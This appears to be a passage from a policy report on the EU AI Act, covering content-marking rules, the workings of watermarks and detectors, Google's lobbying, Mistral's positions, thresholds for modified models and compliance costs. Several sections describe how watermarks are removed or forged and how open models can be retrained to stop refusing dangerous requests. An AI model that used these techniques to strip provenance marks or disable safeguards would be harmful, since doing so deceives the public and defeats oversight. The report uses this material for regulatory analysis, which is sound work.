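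Responding to the incident is a bigger problem for a developer than reporting it. The developer can correct a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Users can also retrain those copies to stop refusing dangerous requests. The final text therefore requires safeguards robust enough for the way a company plans to release its model, and suggests withholding the weights at first as one option. Developers of open models bear most of the burden before publication, when they must judge what people could do with the model if its safeguards no longer worked.

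The chairs also removed the second draft's requirement that developers of open-source models keep monitoring them after taking them off the market, a duty that could have lasted indefinitely. In the final text, monitoring ends when the developer withdraws the model, although copies may remain in use for years.

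## Can developers mark AI-generated content as the rules ask?

The Marking Code explains what Article 50's four criteria for machine-readable marks mean in practice. A reliable method recognises marked content and rarely flags anything else, and a robust method still works after somebody has edited the content. An interoperable method lets people check a picture without knowing which company's system made it, and an effective method gives them a result they can understand.

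For pictures, sound and video, developers can do most of what the rules ask. They can do much less for text, and very little for short text. No method reliably stops a skilled, determined person from removing a mark.

### Four ways to recognise AI output

The simplest way to mark content is to record in the file's metadata that AI generated it. The provider's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the content has changed since it was signed. The best-known format for this metadata is C2PA, an industry standard.

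A valid signature is strong evidence, but the note is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms strip it as readily as they strip rights reservations. Text copied from a chat window has no place for metadata. Readers can't learn anything about a file's origin from a missing note.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In a simple scheme for images, the system makes half of the pixels very slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, following a secret pattern. The detector uses the pattern to compare the average brightness of the two halves. In an ordinary photograph, the averages almost match because the pattern is unrelated to the picture. Over a million pixels, the detector can measure even a difference too small to see. Newer systems use neural networks to write and read the mark, but they still spread a weak signal over a large amount of data.

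Compressing an image weakens its invisible watermark. Cropping or rotating the image shifts the pixels, so the detector has to search for the watermark's new position. Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can remove many invisible watermarks, with little visible damage, by adding noise to the image and using another AI model to reconstruct it.

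A provider that uses fingerprinting stores a condensed description of each output, without changing the output itself, and compares later files with the stored descriptions. This works after resizing or recompression, but a description loose enough to match an edited AI-generated picture may also match a similar photo that a person took.

Logging means keeping the full output, usually text, and searching it later. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day of about 2,000 characters each, the log grows by 2 terabytes a day, or 730 terabytes a year. A large company can easily afford that, which weakens the objection that logs take too much storage. Searching the log for near matches costs more, and a log of video would be thousands of times larger for the same number of outputs.

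Privacy is the better objection, since such a log would include answers about people's illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. The Marking Code therefore lets users control what a provider logs and for how long. This protects users' privacy, but it also lets anyone who wants to pass off AI text as their own keep that text out of the log.

### Why text is hardest

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the system picks the next token from those probabilities. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed hiding a watermark in that choice. The system uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into two random halves, and slightly raises the probabilities of the tokens in one half before picking as usual. The split changes with each new token, so readers see no pattern.

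The detector uses the key to reconstruct every split and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half. A person who knows nothing about the key will hit that half about 50% of the time. For a text of T tokens, the detector computes

z = (hits − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count is above chance. The denominator is the typical random variation in the count.

If the nudge raises the share of hits to 65%, a text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) has 130 hits, and z = 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 human texts of that length would score as high. At the same rate, a text of 20 tokens has 13 hits, and z = 3 / √5 ≈ 1.3. About 13% of human texts of that length would score at least as high by chance, so a detector that flagged texts with this score would wrongly flag many human authors.

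If h is the share of hits, the formula simplifies to z = (2h − 1) × √T, from which one can work out how long a text must be to reach a z of 4:

| Situation (assumed figures) | Share of hits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 65% | about 180 |
| The same prose after paraphrasing | 57.5% | about 710 |
| Text with few free choices, such as software code | 54% | 2,500 |

Paraphrasing weakens the mark because each new word has only an even chance of being in the favoured half, and it also changes the split for the next word. In a later study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to identify marked text that people had thoroughly rewritten, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. The mark may therefore still be detectable in a rewritten two-page essay, but not in a rewritten social media post.

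Software code is hard to watermark for a different reason. The watermark depends on places where several tokens would do equally well, and code has fewer of them. If the only correct next token is a closing bracket, the watermark's nudge either has no effect or breaks the program. Quotations, addresses and sums pose the same problem.

A stronger nudge would raise the share of hits, but it would also make the model choose worse words. At moderate strength, the loss in quality seems small. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tested its SynthID text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

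Logging works better on paraphrased text because it looks for similar meaning, which paraphrasing leaves largely intact. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues searched a database of 15 million generated texts and recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. That error rate is too high for accusing individuals.

Many companies can't apply this kind of watermark at all. A firm that builds a writing assistant on another company's model usually sends a request over the internet and receives finished text, so it never sees the probabilities or controls the choice of tokens. It can have a second program reword the text and add a mark, though this may change the meaning, or it can depend on the model's developer to mark the text.

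### Two layers, and one for text

The chairs of the Marking Code started with a broad set of duties in December 2025 and narrowed it twice:

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | "Multiple", without a number | At least two | At least two, but one for free-form text and some closed products |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Compulsory "where necessary" | Optional | Optional, and never enough alone |
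| Text | Watermark and a signed certificate of origin | Watermark unless the text is very short; certificate optional | Watermark from 200 tokens; no certificate |
| Marking by model developers | Compulsory | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Detector for the provider's marks | Free, with confidence scores | Free, with an indication of confidence | Free, with limits on access for text |
| Recognising AI content without any mark | Compulsory for model developers | Optional | Optional |

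The two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, fail in different circumstances. Suppose platforms strip the metadata from half of all AI images, and editing destroys the watermark in one image in ten. If the failures are unrelated, only one image in twenty loses both.

Bontcheva and colleagues wrote in their first draft that the public consultation and experts had recommended using several layers of marking more often than any other approach. Fact-checkers and researchers are particularly interested in the watermark, because the content that reaches them has often passed through several platforms. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, notes that fact-checkers and researchers now have to upload images by hand to each AI provider's system. It expects the code to let others build automatic checks that work even when an image has lost its metadata.

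The second draft required two layers of marking for all output, but a chat answer cannot hold metadata, so the watermark was the only compulsory technique that could be used for it. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), accepts a single layer for free-form text. It does the same for physical products that keep their output inside a closed environment and mainly give instructions.

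The chairs set the limit at 200 tokens because they considered watermarking to have "at least a basic level of reliability" from that length, and they expect the limit to fall. The calculation above gives a similar figure, but it assumes unedited, ordinary prose. The code of practice has no separate limit for software, although the chairs asked for advice on that problem in December.

The two kinds of text also overlap. Text in PDF, Word or HTML files counts as "containerised" and needs both layers, while text "shown on a website" is an example of free-form text. Web pages are HTML, so a provider could place the same article in either category.

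The robustness requirements are ambitious for text. Marks should survive typical alterations, including paraphrasing and "translation cycles", in which someone translates a text into another language and back. No known watermark comes close to doing this for short texts. Companies can still comply because the duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible" and in line with the state of the art, but a supervisor therefore has little to enforce.

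### What Google asked for

After the second draft, Google sent a 29-page response with fifteen requests, which is in the German lobby register despite the words "Attorney-client privilege" on every page. It called the draft an improvement on the first but warned that the code risked becoming "an unattractive option" for showing compliance. Eleven of the requests concerned providers. The main ones fared as follows:

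| Request | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Require only one layer of marking | Only for free-form text and some closed products |
| Delete the second, publicly readable watermark | No longer compulsory, but still an option |
| Drop the rule that a fragment of the content should be enough for detection | Yes |
| Allow marking tools from companies that have not joined the code | Yes |
| Stop encouraging developers to mark at model level | No |
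| Delete the duty to preserve existing marks | Narrower: metadata only, with exceptions |
| Make detectors voluntary | No |
| Failing that, drop confidence scores and the rule on hosting in the EU | Yes |
| Failing that, let providers withdraw detectors | Normally only if they offer an equally good replacement |
| Delete the shared repository and common detection interface | Yes, but a new duty to connect detectors replaced them |
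| Remove the duties on testing, training and compliance records, or make them optional | No, though some became lighter |

Google thus got many specific rules removed, but the chairs kept the main structure of two layers and a free detector. In one place the final text closely follows Google's wording. Google wanted the privacy duties for logging "confined to their own design and implementation of the system", and in the final text the measure is "confined to the Signatory's own design and implementation of the AI system". Other companies may have submitted the same phrase, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

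Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists hosting detectors in the EU or using them locally among the final duties. That rule was in the second draft, but the final text only requires online detectors to be accessible to users in the EU and to comply with EU data protection law.

### Which technical objections hold up?

Google objected to two layers mainly on legal grounds. It argued that Article 50 requires marking in "a machine-readable format", in the singular, and that a provider has done enough once it uses the best available technique. The chairs instead relied on the four quality criteria, which no single technique meets for images, sound or video. Google could hardly have argued that two layers were impossible, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes the company's work on both C2PA and its own watermark, SynthID. Cost is a more serious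 concern for a small provider without such tools, though it can use tools made by others.

The objection to detecting a mark from a fragment is sound. Google gave the example of a user who pastes an AI-generated picture into a larger collage. If someone checks only a corner with no AI content, the detector finds nothing, and that person may conclude that the whole collage is authentic. A smaller piece also contains less of the signal, which makes the mark statistically harder to detect.

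Google was also right that signed certificates are poorly suited to chat answers. The latest C2PA specification had added a way to attach them to plain text, but Google reported that the Unicode organisation, which maintains the standard for encoding characters, considered the method unworkable. Even a perfect certificate would be a separate file that few people would pass on with the text.

The publicly readable watermark would have let anyone find out which company's detector to use. Google called it unproven at scale, particularly for audio. The second draft conceded that such a mark "cannot provide security guarantees", since a mark that everyone can read is easier to forge or remove. But Bontcheva and colleagues had wanted it to direct people to the right detector, with the secret watermark serving as the evidence. A mark can be useful for that purpose even if a determined forger can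 tamper with it, so the weakness did not rule it out.

Google argued that nobody can guarantee a mark will survive deliberate attacks. A 2023 proof by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues supports this. It shows that, under plausible assumptions, an attacker who can judge the content's quality and make small changes to it can eventually remove any watermark without ruining the content. The code requires companies to test their marks against realistic attacks, which they can do, but it does not require them to guarantee resistance.

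Google's most important security argument was that public detectors can help people remove marks. Someone can edit a picture, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. The chairs dropped confidence scores, which make this easier by showing whether each edit helped. Limiting the number of requests also makes removal harder, but journalists, researchers and several other groups must have unlimited free access.

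Keeping detectors private would not solve the problem, at least for text. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn enough about several text watermarks, just by querying the marked model, to remove them or forge them in other text. The attacks cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Forgery may be the greater danger for the public, because it can make a person's genuine words look like AI output.

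For free-form text, the chairs accepted part of the argument. A provider may limit its text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, until the technology improves. False alarms are another good reason to limit access, because a teacher might treat a result as proof, while a journalist can treat it as one clue among several. At a threshold of z = 4, a detector flags about 3 in 100,000 human texts by chance, or about 300 in every ten million checked.

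Google's weakest technical claim, for which it cited no study, is that marking at model level is less robust and harms quality more than marking at system level. This may be true of marks trained into the model's parameters. But the final text also counts marks added while the model generates its output as model-level marking. SynthID marks text this way.

The first draft required parameter-level marks for models with public weights, where users can switch off separate marking software. The chairs admitted in their glossary that the security of these marks is "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key in some form. The second draft dropped the requirement.

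### A duty that downstream firms cannot meet alone

Google had a good legal reason to oppose compulsory marking by model developers, because Article 50 applies to AI systems, not models. The chairs made this marking voluntary in their second draft.

That left downstream providers with a legal duty and no sure way to fulfil it. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), four trade associations complained that companies building on other firms' models "cannot implement text watermarking" without access to the stage where the model generates its output. This is correct for watermarks that work through word choice, and it is the strongest feasibility objection in the dispute. The remedy is for model developers to offer marking as part of their service. The first draft required this, but Google did not want the code even to encourage it.

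The final text encourages model developers to build in watermarking and supply detectors before they release a model. Downstream firms may rely on those tools and on the developer's test results, but they remain responsible if the marks don't work. A small firm will probably have to choose its model partly based on whether the developer marks the output.

### The industry letter and the final guidelines

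The associations' letter of 3 July 2026 was about the Commission's separate draft guidelines on Article 50. These explain which content and companies the duties cover, while the code describes how to comply. The consultation on the draft had closed a month earlier. BSA, which represents software companies, signed the letter with CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Information Technology Industry Council.

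The associations asked the Commission to accept a single marking measure for "lower-risk outputs, in line with the Code of Practice". But the code's exceptions depend on whether text can hold metadata and whether content can leave a product, rather than on risk, so a harmless holiday picture needs two layers of marking like any other image. The associations also wanted flexibility for text until watermarking matures, a definition of "very short text" like the one in the code, and an assurance that AI translations and summaries would not automatically need marking.

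The European Commission approved the final guidelines on 20 July in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission kept its technical advice very general, which suits companies that had asked for less prescriptive guidance. But the Commission had found no single technique that currently meets the Act's standards, so providers generally need several. The associations therefore did not get a general exception for low-risk content.

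Their other worry was that regulators would treat a voluntary code as the minimum for everyone. The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission wants them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules and to be read alongside the code. As with the GPAI Code, companies that do not join must justify their own measures, but here the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess those measures individually. A company can use another method, but it will probably have to explain why that method works as well as the code's two layers.

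### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Google announced its signature on 24 July. The Commission lets companies sign the provider and deployer sections separately, but not individual commitments. By signing the provider section, Google therefore accepted the free detector and the second layer that it had opposed a few months earlier.

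The European Commission (2026) reports that the provider section had 103 signatories by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs and several companies that sell marking tools. The deployer section had 219 signatories, including Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania. Many organisations signed both sections, so there were 266 signatories in total.

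These companies still have to connect their detectors. At present, someone who finds a suspicious picture without metadata may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer a way to avoid this. They can use a standard interface that forwards the picture to the right detector, put a readable signpost in the content, share a detector with other companies, or use another solution that works as well. A forwarding interface would let Google keep SynthID's inner workings secret, so Google's objection that interoperability exposes trade secrets is weaker against the final text than against the second draft's shared repository.

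Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the November list for providers. They may still mark their content, since a company can use the same techniques without signing the code. Google names Apple among the companies it works with on transparency tools.

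## What do European model developers object to, and do they differ from American firms?

The most detailed objections to both codes came from American companies, especially Google. European developers have publicly argued about broader questions: whether the EU should regulate models at all, when the duties should start, and how a company with few lawyers can meet them. Their emphasis has also shifted. Mistral AI fought binding rules for models in 2023, but by 2026 it treated the AI Act as one of many European problems.

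### The 2023 campaign against binding rules

In June 2023 the European Parliament moved to put duties on developers of foundation models, the usual name at the time for general-purpose models. In the lobbying that followed, the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). But the campaign group thinks two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were decisive. Mistral, then only a few months old, opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, the company put Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs who had influence with President Macron, in charge of EU relations.

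Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed a stricter regime for the most capable models, with adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. Germany, France and Italy refused, and the talks deadlocked on 10 November (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Taylor Wessing (2023) calls their refusal a sudden U-turn under pressure from national AI companies. Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared that strict rules would put them at a massive disadvantage to American and Chinese competitors.

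Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also objected on principle. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He compared a model to the programming language C, which governments leave alone even though they ban malware written in it.

Mensch's comparison of models to programming languages is weak in one respect, because a capable model can find a security flaw and write the attack code, while a programming language does none of an attacker's work. A model's developer also makes choices that no later user can see or undo, such as which books to train on. If the law covered only uses, hospitals and software firms would be responsible for those choices, and Europe has far more such companies than model developers. Mensch's argument was stronger for harms that depend on the setting, as the later dispute over discrimination showed.

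The three governments then wrote a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The December agreement instead made the duties binding and kept a stricter tier for the most capable models, leaving codes only as a voluntary way to show compliance. The start-ups clearly pressed their governments, but it is harder to tell how much they influenced the French and German governments, which had their own reasons to want national AI champions.

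### The open letter of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 45 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock". The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* puts the number of executives at 46. They wanted a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, which began the following month, and on those for high-risk AI systems, due a year later. They also wanted simpler rules, and practical standards and guidance before enforcement began.

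The EU AI Champions Initiative, which Silicon Canals describes as a coalition of over 120 industrial leaders and AI innovators, organised the letter. Mistral and Black Forest Labs signed it, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Most of the signatories named in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* are companies that mainly use AI, such as Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies. The signatories complained that complex rules threatened the ability of all industries to deploy AI at the necessary scale. The letter is therefore better evidence of what large AI users wanted than of which model duties European developers found unworkable.

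The complaint about missing guidance was fair at the time. The GPAI Code was two months late, and the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines for general-purpose models. Both came out within 15 days of the complaint. The standards for high-risk systems remained late, and in 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules for those systems.

Some governments were sympathetic. Poland had raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had considered some form of delay before the Commission ruled it out. The law firm King & Spalding judged in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) that any other signal would have been "politically unbearable". The refusal hurt model developers less than it seemed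 to, because the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

IAPP reports that American companies, like European ones, were asking for a delay. Meta had gone further in a confidential paper, calling the second draft of the GPAI Code "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

### Is regulation Mistral's main problem?

Mensch sounded much calmer in March 2025, four months before he signed the letter. He said the Act might have been premature and too focused on technology, but that regulation was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*, reported that Mensch put more weight on the fragmented market and on how ambitious European companies were about adopting AI. As an example, he said at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona that Europe's many telecoms operators make large-scale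 deployment more complex, so mergers among the larger companies "could be an asset" (Euronews, 2025).

The two positions are compatible if Mensch thought the law was tolerable but the guidance was too late. Mistral also had a commercial reason to join the letter, because it sells to large industrial companies like those that signed. It later signed the GPAI Code.

Mistral AI's April 2026 playbook for European AI follows the order of priorities Mensch set out in March 2025. Only two of its first eighteen measures aim to cut the burden of digital regulation. The others concern visas, doctoral funding, company law, bank accounts, share options, investment and public purchasing. Mistral points out that only 20% of EU companies have adopted AI, and that Europe accounts for 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States.

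On the AI Act, Mistral wants clearer documentation requirements, faster delivery of standards and a definition of the thresholds for systemic risk. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. More broadly, it wants common templates across the AI Act and data-protection law, a single platform for reporting incidents, and exemptions for companies that have already met an equivalent duty under another law.

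Google or Microsoft could support nearly all of this. Many regulators could too, except for Mistral's proposal that new rules apply only once the standards and guidelines for them are available. That would spare companies a repeat of July 2025, but it would also mean that a committee running late could keep a law passed by Parliament from taking effect. Companies help write harmonised standards, so those that dislike a rule would have a reason to work slowly.

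Mistral differs from the American firms on public purchasing. It wants public bodies in strategic sectors to prefer companies under European control, and EU institutions to use European AI wherever a viable option exists. It also proposes requiring AI providers with annual revenues above €500 million to publish independently verified life-cycle assessments of their systems, including carbon and water use, before they can compete for public contracts. In its comments on the GPAI Code, Google had called detailed disclosure of energy use disproportionate.

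Mistral's proposal looks self-serving because it would mainly affect much larger American rivals, but Mistral could soon be subject to it too. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French lawmakers*.

The contrast between Google and Mistral is partly due to the kind of document each wrote. Google's papers are comments on drafts, written for officials who could change a clause. Mistral wrote its playbook for a wide audience, so it had little reason to list any objections to particular clauses there.

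### Safety talk and dependence

Mensch's sharpest remarks about regulation in 2026 concerned the debate in the United States. In June he accused American competitors of "marketing of fear" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to keep others from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September, amid American calls to slow and regulate AI, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

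By October, Mensch was arguing with European leaders who had suggested that Europe leave the most advanced models to the United States and China and concentrate on using them. He called this "a fundamental mistake" and warned that Europe would get "leftovers". He wrote that whoever owns a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agreed, saying "We need our own models." Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers, thought applications offered larger gains.

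The two sides of this disagreement need different things from the AI Act. Developers such as Mistral have to write the documentation, while companies that build on other firms' models receive it. Every duty the Act removes from model developers leaves those companies with less information about what they are selling.

### Relief that stops at 250 employees

Complying with Article 53 is harder for smaller developers than for Google, because much of the work is the same however many customers a company has. Each developer has to write a copyright policy, document each model and follow several hundred pages of codes, guidelines and templates. A large company can divide that work among lawyers, engineers and policy staff and spread the cost over a much higher turnover, while in a start-up the work may fall to a founder.

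The lighter rules for small and medium-sized firms and the open-source exemption do little for Europe's best-known developers. The EU usually defines such firms as having fewer than 250 employees, and Mistral had 1,000 by May 2026, so it must list the same share of its scraped domains as Google does. Black Forest Labs released the weights of its FLUX.1 [dev] image model for non-commercial use and sold licences to businesses, so the exemption does not cover that model.

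### When does adapting a model make a company its provider?

Many more European firms adapt models than train them from scratch. They might take an open model and train it further on medical records, or on text in Polish. If that made them providers, each firm would need its own documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary.

The AI Office put its first answer out for comment in April 2025, with a deadline of 22 May. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) set out lines that the Commission moved considerably by July:

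| Question | Draft of April 2025 | Guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When does a model normally count as general-purpose? | Above 10^22 operations, if it generates text or images | Above 10^23 operations, if it generates text, speech, images or video |
| When does a company that modifies a model become a provider? | Above about 3.3 × 10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original | Above a third of the computation used to train the original |
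| What if the original has systemic risk? | Above about 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Above a third of the original's computation |

The first change took many small models out of the rules altogether. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, needs

6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations.

The draft would have treated its developer as a provider of a general-purpose model, but the final guidelines normally do not. Such a training run costs only about $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the earlier retraining example, so the draft would have applied to university groups and very small companies that put a model on the market.

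The second change matters more to firms that adapt large models. Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters that its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a Polish company trains it further on 20 billion tokens of Polish text:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

The company uses more than three times the draft's limit, so it would have become a provider under that rule. The final limit is a third of 6 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24, which is 600 times the draft's. The company uses less than 1% of the final limit.

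This kind of training does not change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out of the comparison. In effect, the Commission asks whether the company trained on more than a third as much data as the original developer did, which here means about 3.3 trillion tokens. The draft's fixed limit would have been 5.6 billion tokens for this model, but 560 billion for a model with one billion parameters. The AI Office would thus have treated the same Polish dataset differently depending on the size of the model. The European Commission says it chose the relative test to treat large and small models equally.

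A Commission spokesperson gave the more practical reason that many European businesses only modify existing models, and a small modification should not burden them unduly (quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). A company whose modification is large enough to bring it under the rules has to document only its own changes and the data it added. It takes on the systemic-risk duties only if the original model had systemic risk.

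The test can be hard to apply because a company must know how much computation went into the original model, and the GPAI Code's documentation form does not give downstream providers that figure. They can try to estimate it, but even with an open model they may not know the number of training tokens. If they can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the Commission uses its general threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, that is 60 times stricter than the normal test, although the Polish company would still pass.

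The relative test also seems to leave a gap that the draft had closed. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office had wanted to make the second company responsible, because nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks before. Under the final test, the company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally become a provider. The Commission calls the test indicative, which leaves it room to decide otherwise.

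Computation is a poor measure of danger because retraining an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of the computation the test requires.

### Do the rules favour large American firms?

The AI Act does not impose more duties on European model developers than on American ones. Article 55 is by far the most demanding part of the model rules, and it applies to the few companies with the most capable models, most of them American. Most developers outside the EU also have to appoint a representative there.

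The claim is stronger when burdens are measured relative to company size, because a company pays much the same fixed costs whether it has 1,000 employees or 100,000. Large companies also qualify more easily for the exception from external evaluation, and some already have their own watermarks. The provider workshops gave the biggest American companies direct access to the chairs.

These are mostly advantages of size, and an American start-up would lack them too. There is also little sign that the large companies sought strict European rules to keep competitors out. Google and Meta spent 2025 trying to loosen the GPAI Code. Mensch's accusation was against OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the American debate. Even if he is right about their motives, a rule that suits a market leader may still be justified by the risk it addresses.

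Mid-sized companies such as Mistral have the best case, because they are too large for the relief meant for small firms but much smaller than their competitors. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, which will make it harder to keep new models below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a company training with 3 × 10^25 operations would normally avoid the systemic-risk duties, while one using 5 × 10^26 would not. But training methods improve, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations today may be able to do things that needed far more computation two years ago. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, though it would have to justify each decision.

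## How large is the compliance burden?

Most published figures for the cost of the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, rather than general-purpose models. Many are based on one study that CEPS, Wavestone and the consultancy ICF wrote for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. (CEPS and Wavestone later helped the AI Office run the drafting of the GPAI Code.) The three organisations estimated that compliance would cost 17% of the investment in a high-risk system for a company that did none of the required work already. Setting up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking the company's own work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year.

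Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) used this to estimate that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry US think tank. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that he had probably applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the study behind that figure assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting for this reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion, or about €600 million a year, before subtracting the cost of anything companies do anyway.

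The €31 billion figure remained in use after it was corrected. Five years later, the head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE put it in the headline of an article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). She estimates that the whole Act will cost €3.3 billion a year, and that a firm with 50 workers that makes a high-risk tool will face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. She cites the 2021 study for the lower figure. The upper one seems to be the sum of three amounts from the German AI Association, although she describes one of them in a footnote as an annual cost. That association's researchers interviewed 23 AI providers, including Mistral, according to *Making digital regulation work*, but they were studying technical standards, which mainly support the high-risk rules.

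The official figures have weaknesses too. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Commission expected the Act to add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that the calculations used an hourly wage of €32, which he considered far too low for AI developers and compliance lawyers. In *Risky Business Safe Bets*, a study of German start-ups, the appliedAI Institute asks the EU to revisit the assumed share of AI systems that are high-risk. The choice of method can affect the estimate more than either assumption. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform puts the cost for a small provider at about €4 million if calculated as a share of the AI market's value, at €301,200 by another method, and at €229,444 if the firm gets help from EU-backed innovation hubs and testing centres.

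The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the 2026 amendment, estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Simpler rules for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025). The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic. The estimates also mostly concern high-risk systems.

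### Estimates for model developers

There appears to be only one itemised estimate for developers of general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank published it during the final negotiations to argue that strict rules were affordable. It priced Article 28b of Parliament's draft, which was broader than the final law in several respects. The estimate assumes five extra employees for at least three months to test each model, outside evaluators at $3,000 a day, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The Future Society then compared the total with the cost of building the model, including buying the chips:

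| Training computation (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest model, the percentage is low largely because staff costs make up €41 million of the €61 million. The Future Society derived that €41 million by halving OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A European start-up might instead employ 20 people at €150,000 each and rent its chips. At the speed and price in the earlier examples, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million. The model would then cost roughly €4.3 million in total, and the same compliance work would equal 19% of that.

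Under the final Act, however, this start-up would have to do much less. A model of that size is normally below the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer doesn't need the evaluations, and only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. Only technical documentation would remain of the items that The Future Society priced. The Commission had estimated its cost at €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk system. But the think tank left out the copyright policy and the training-data summary, which the start-up would still have to produce, and the protection of a model's weights from theft, which is probably expensive for the largest developers.

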